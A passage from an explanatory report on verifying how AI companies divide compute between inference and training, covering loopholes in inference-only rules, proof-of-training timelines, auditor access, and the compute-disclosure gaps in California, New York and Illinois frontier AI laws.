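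Under an inference-only rule, a company could also legally spend months producing reinforcement learning rollouts with an approved model, then train on them as soon as the rule ended. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the two biggest pitfalls of devoting all compute to inference are this stockpiling and continued improvements in inference efficiency.

Larsen reports a related objection to Plan A from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Davidson calls the compute that the plan would keep away from capabilities research "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. Under an inference-only rule, this compute would include nearly every GPU that serves customers. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan could instead limit total compute, which might also be easier to enforce.

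Timing also supports Lui's position. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years to build a working proof of training. That work would finish at the end of 2029 if it started now, but around the end of 2030 or 2031 if it started after one to two years of work on inference tools. So it seems reasonable to deploy inference checks first, but a mistake to delay research on training checks until those are deployed.

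AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for new technology. The auditors could then read the code behind a log entry and ask the researchers what it was for, which is the only direct way to determine its purpose. However, each state would have to show its rival's auditors much of what network taps and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to keep secret.

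### What American state laws require

No law described here requires a company to publish how it divides its compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with high revenue have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

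New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

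None of these duties requires evidence from the hardware, such as attestation reports, power readings or re-execution. Developers even calculate for themselves the FLOP count that determines whether the California law covers them. That count includes compute used for later reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't mention rollouts, the outputs a model generates during that training. If a company trained once on each generated token and left out the compute used to generate them, its count for reinforcement learning would be a quarter lower.

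The threshold may also miss some of the most capable models, a risk that *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* links to the shift towards using more computation when models are run. In December 2026, a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest recent models may still have used more, and one such model is enough to bring a developer under the California law. But a developer that kept every model just below the threshold would not be covered.

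Dean and Larsen would first have companies put their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. A false disclosure could then carry a legal penalty, but a small one. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the example run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $138 million, so a $1 million penalty would add less than 1 per cent to the cost. This is presumably why they want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

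The Illinois audits are the closest existing opportunity to compare a company's records with its machines. But an auditor who arrives once a year would have 26 fortnightly disclosures to check, and can't measure how much power a GPU drew months earlier. Auditors can use hardware evidence in the first audits in 2028 only if companies start keeping signed readings before the audited period begins.
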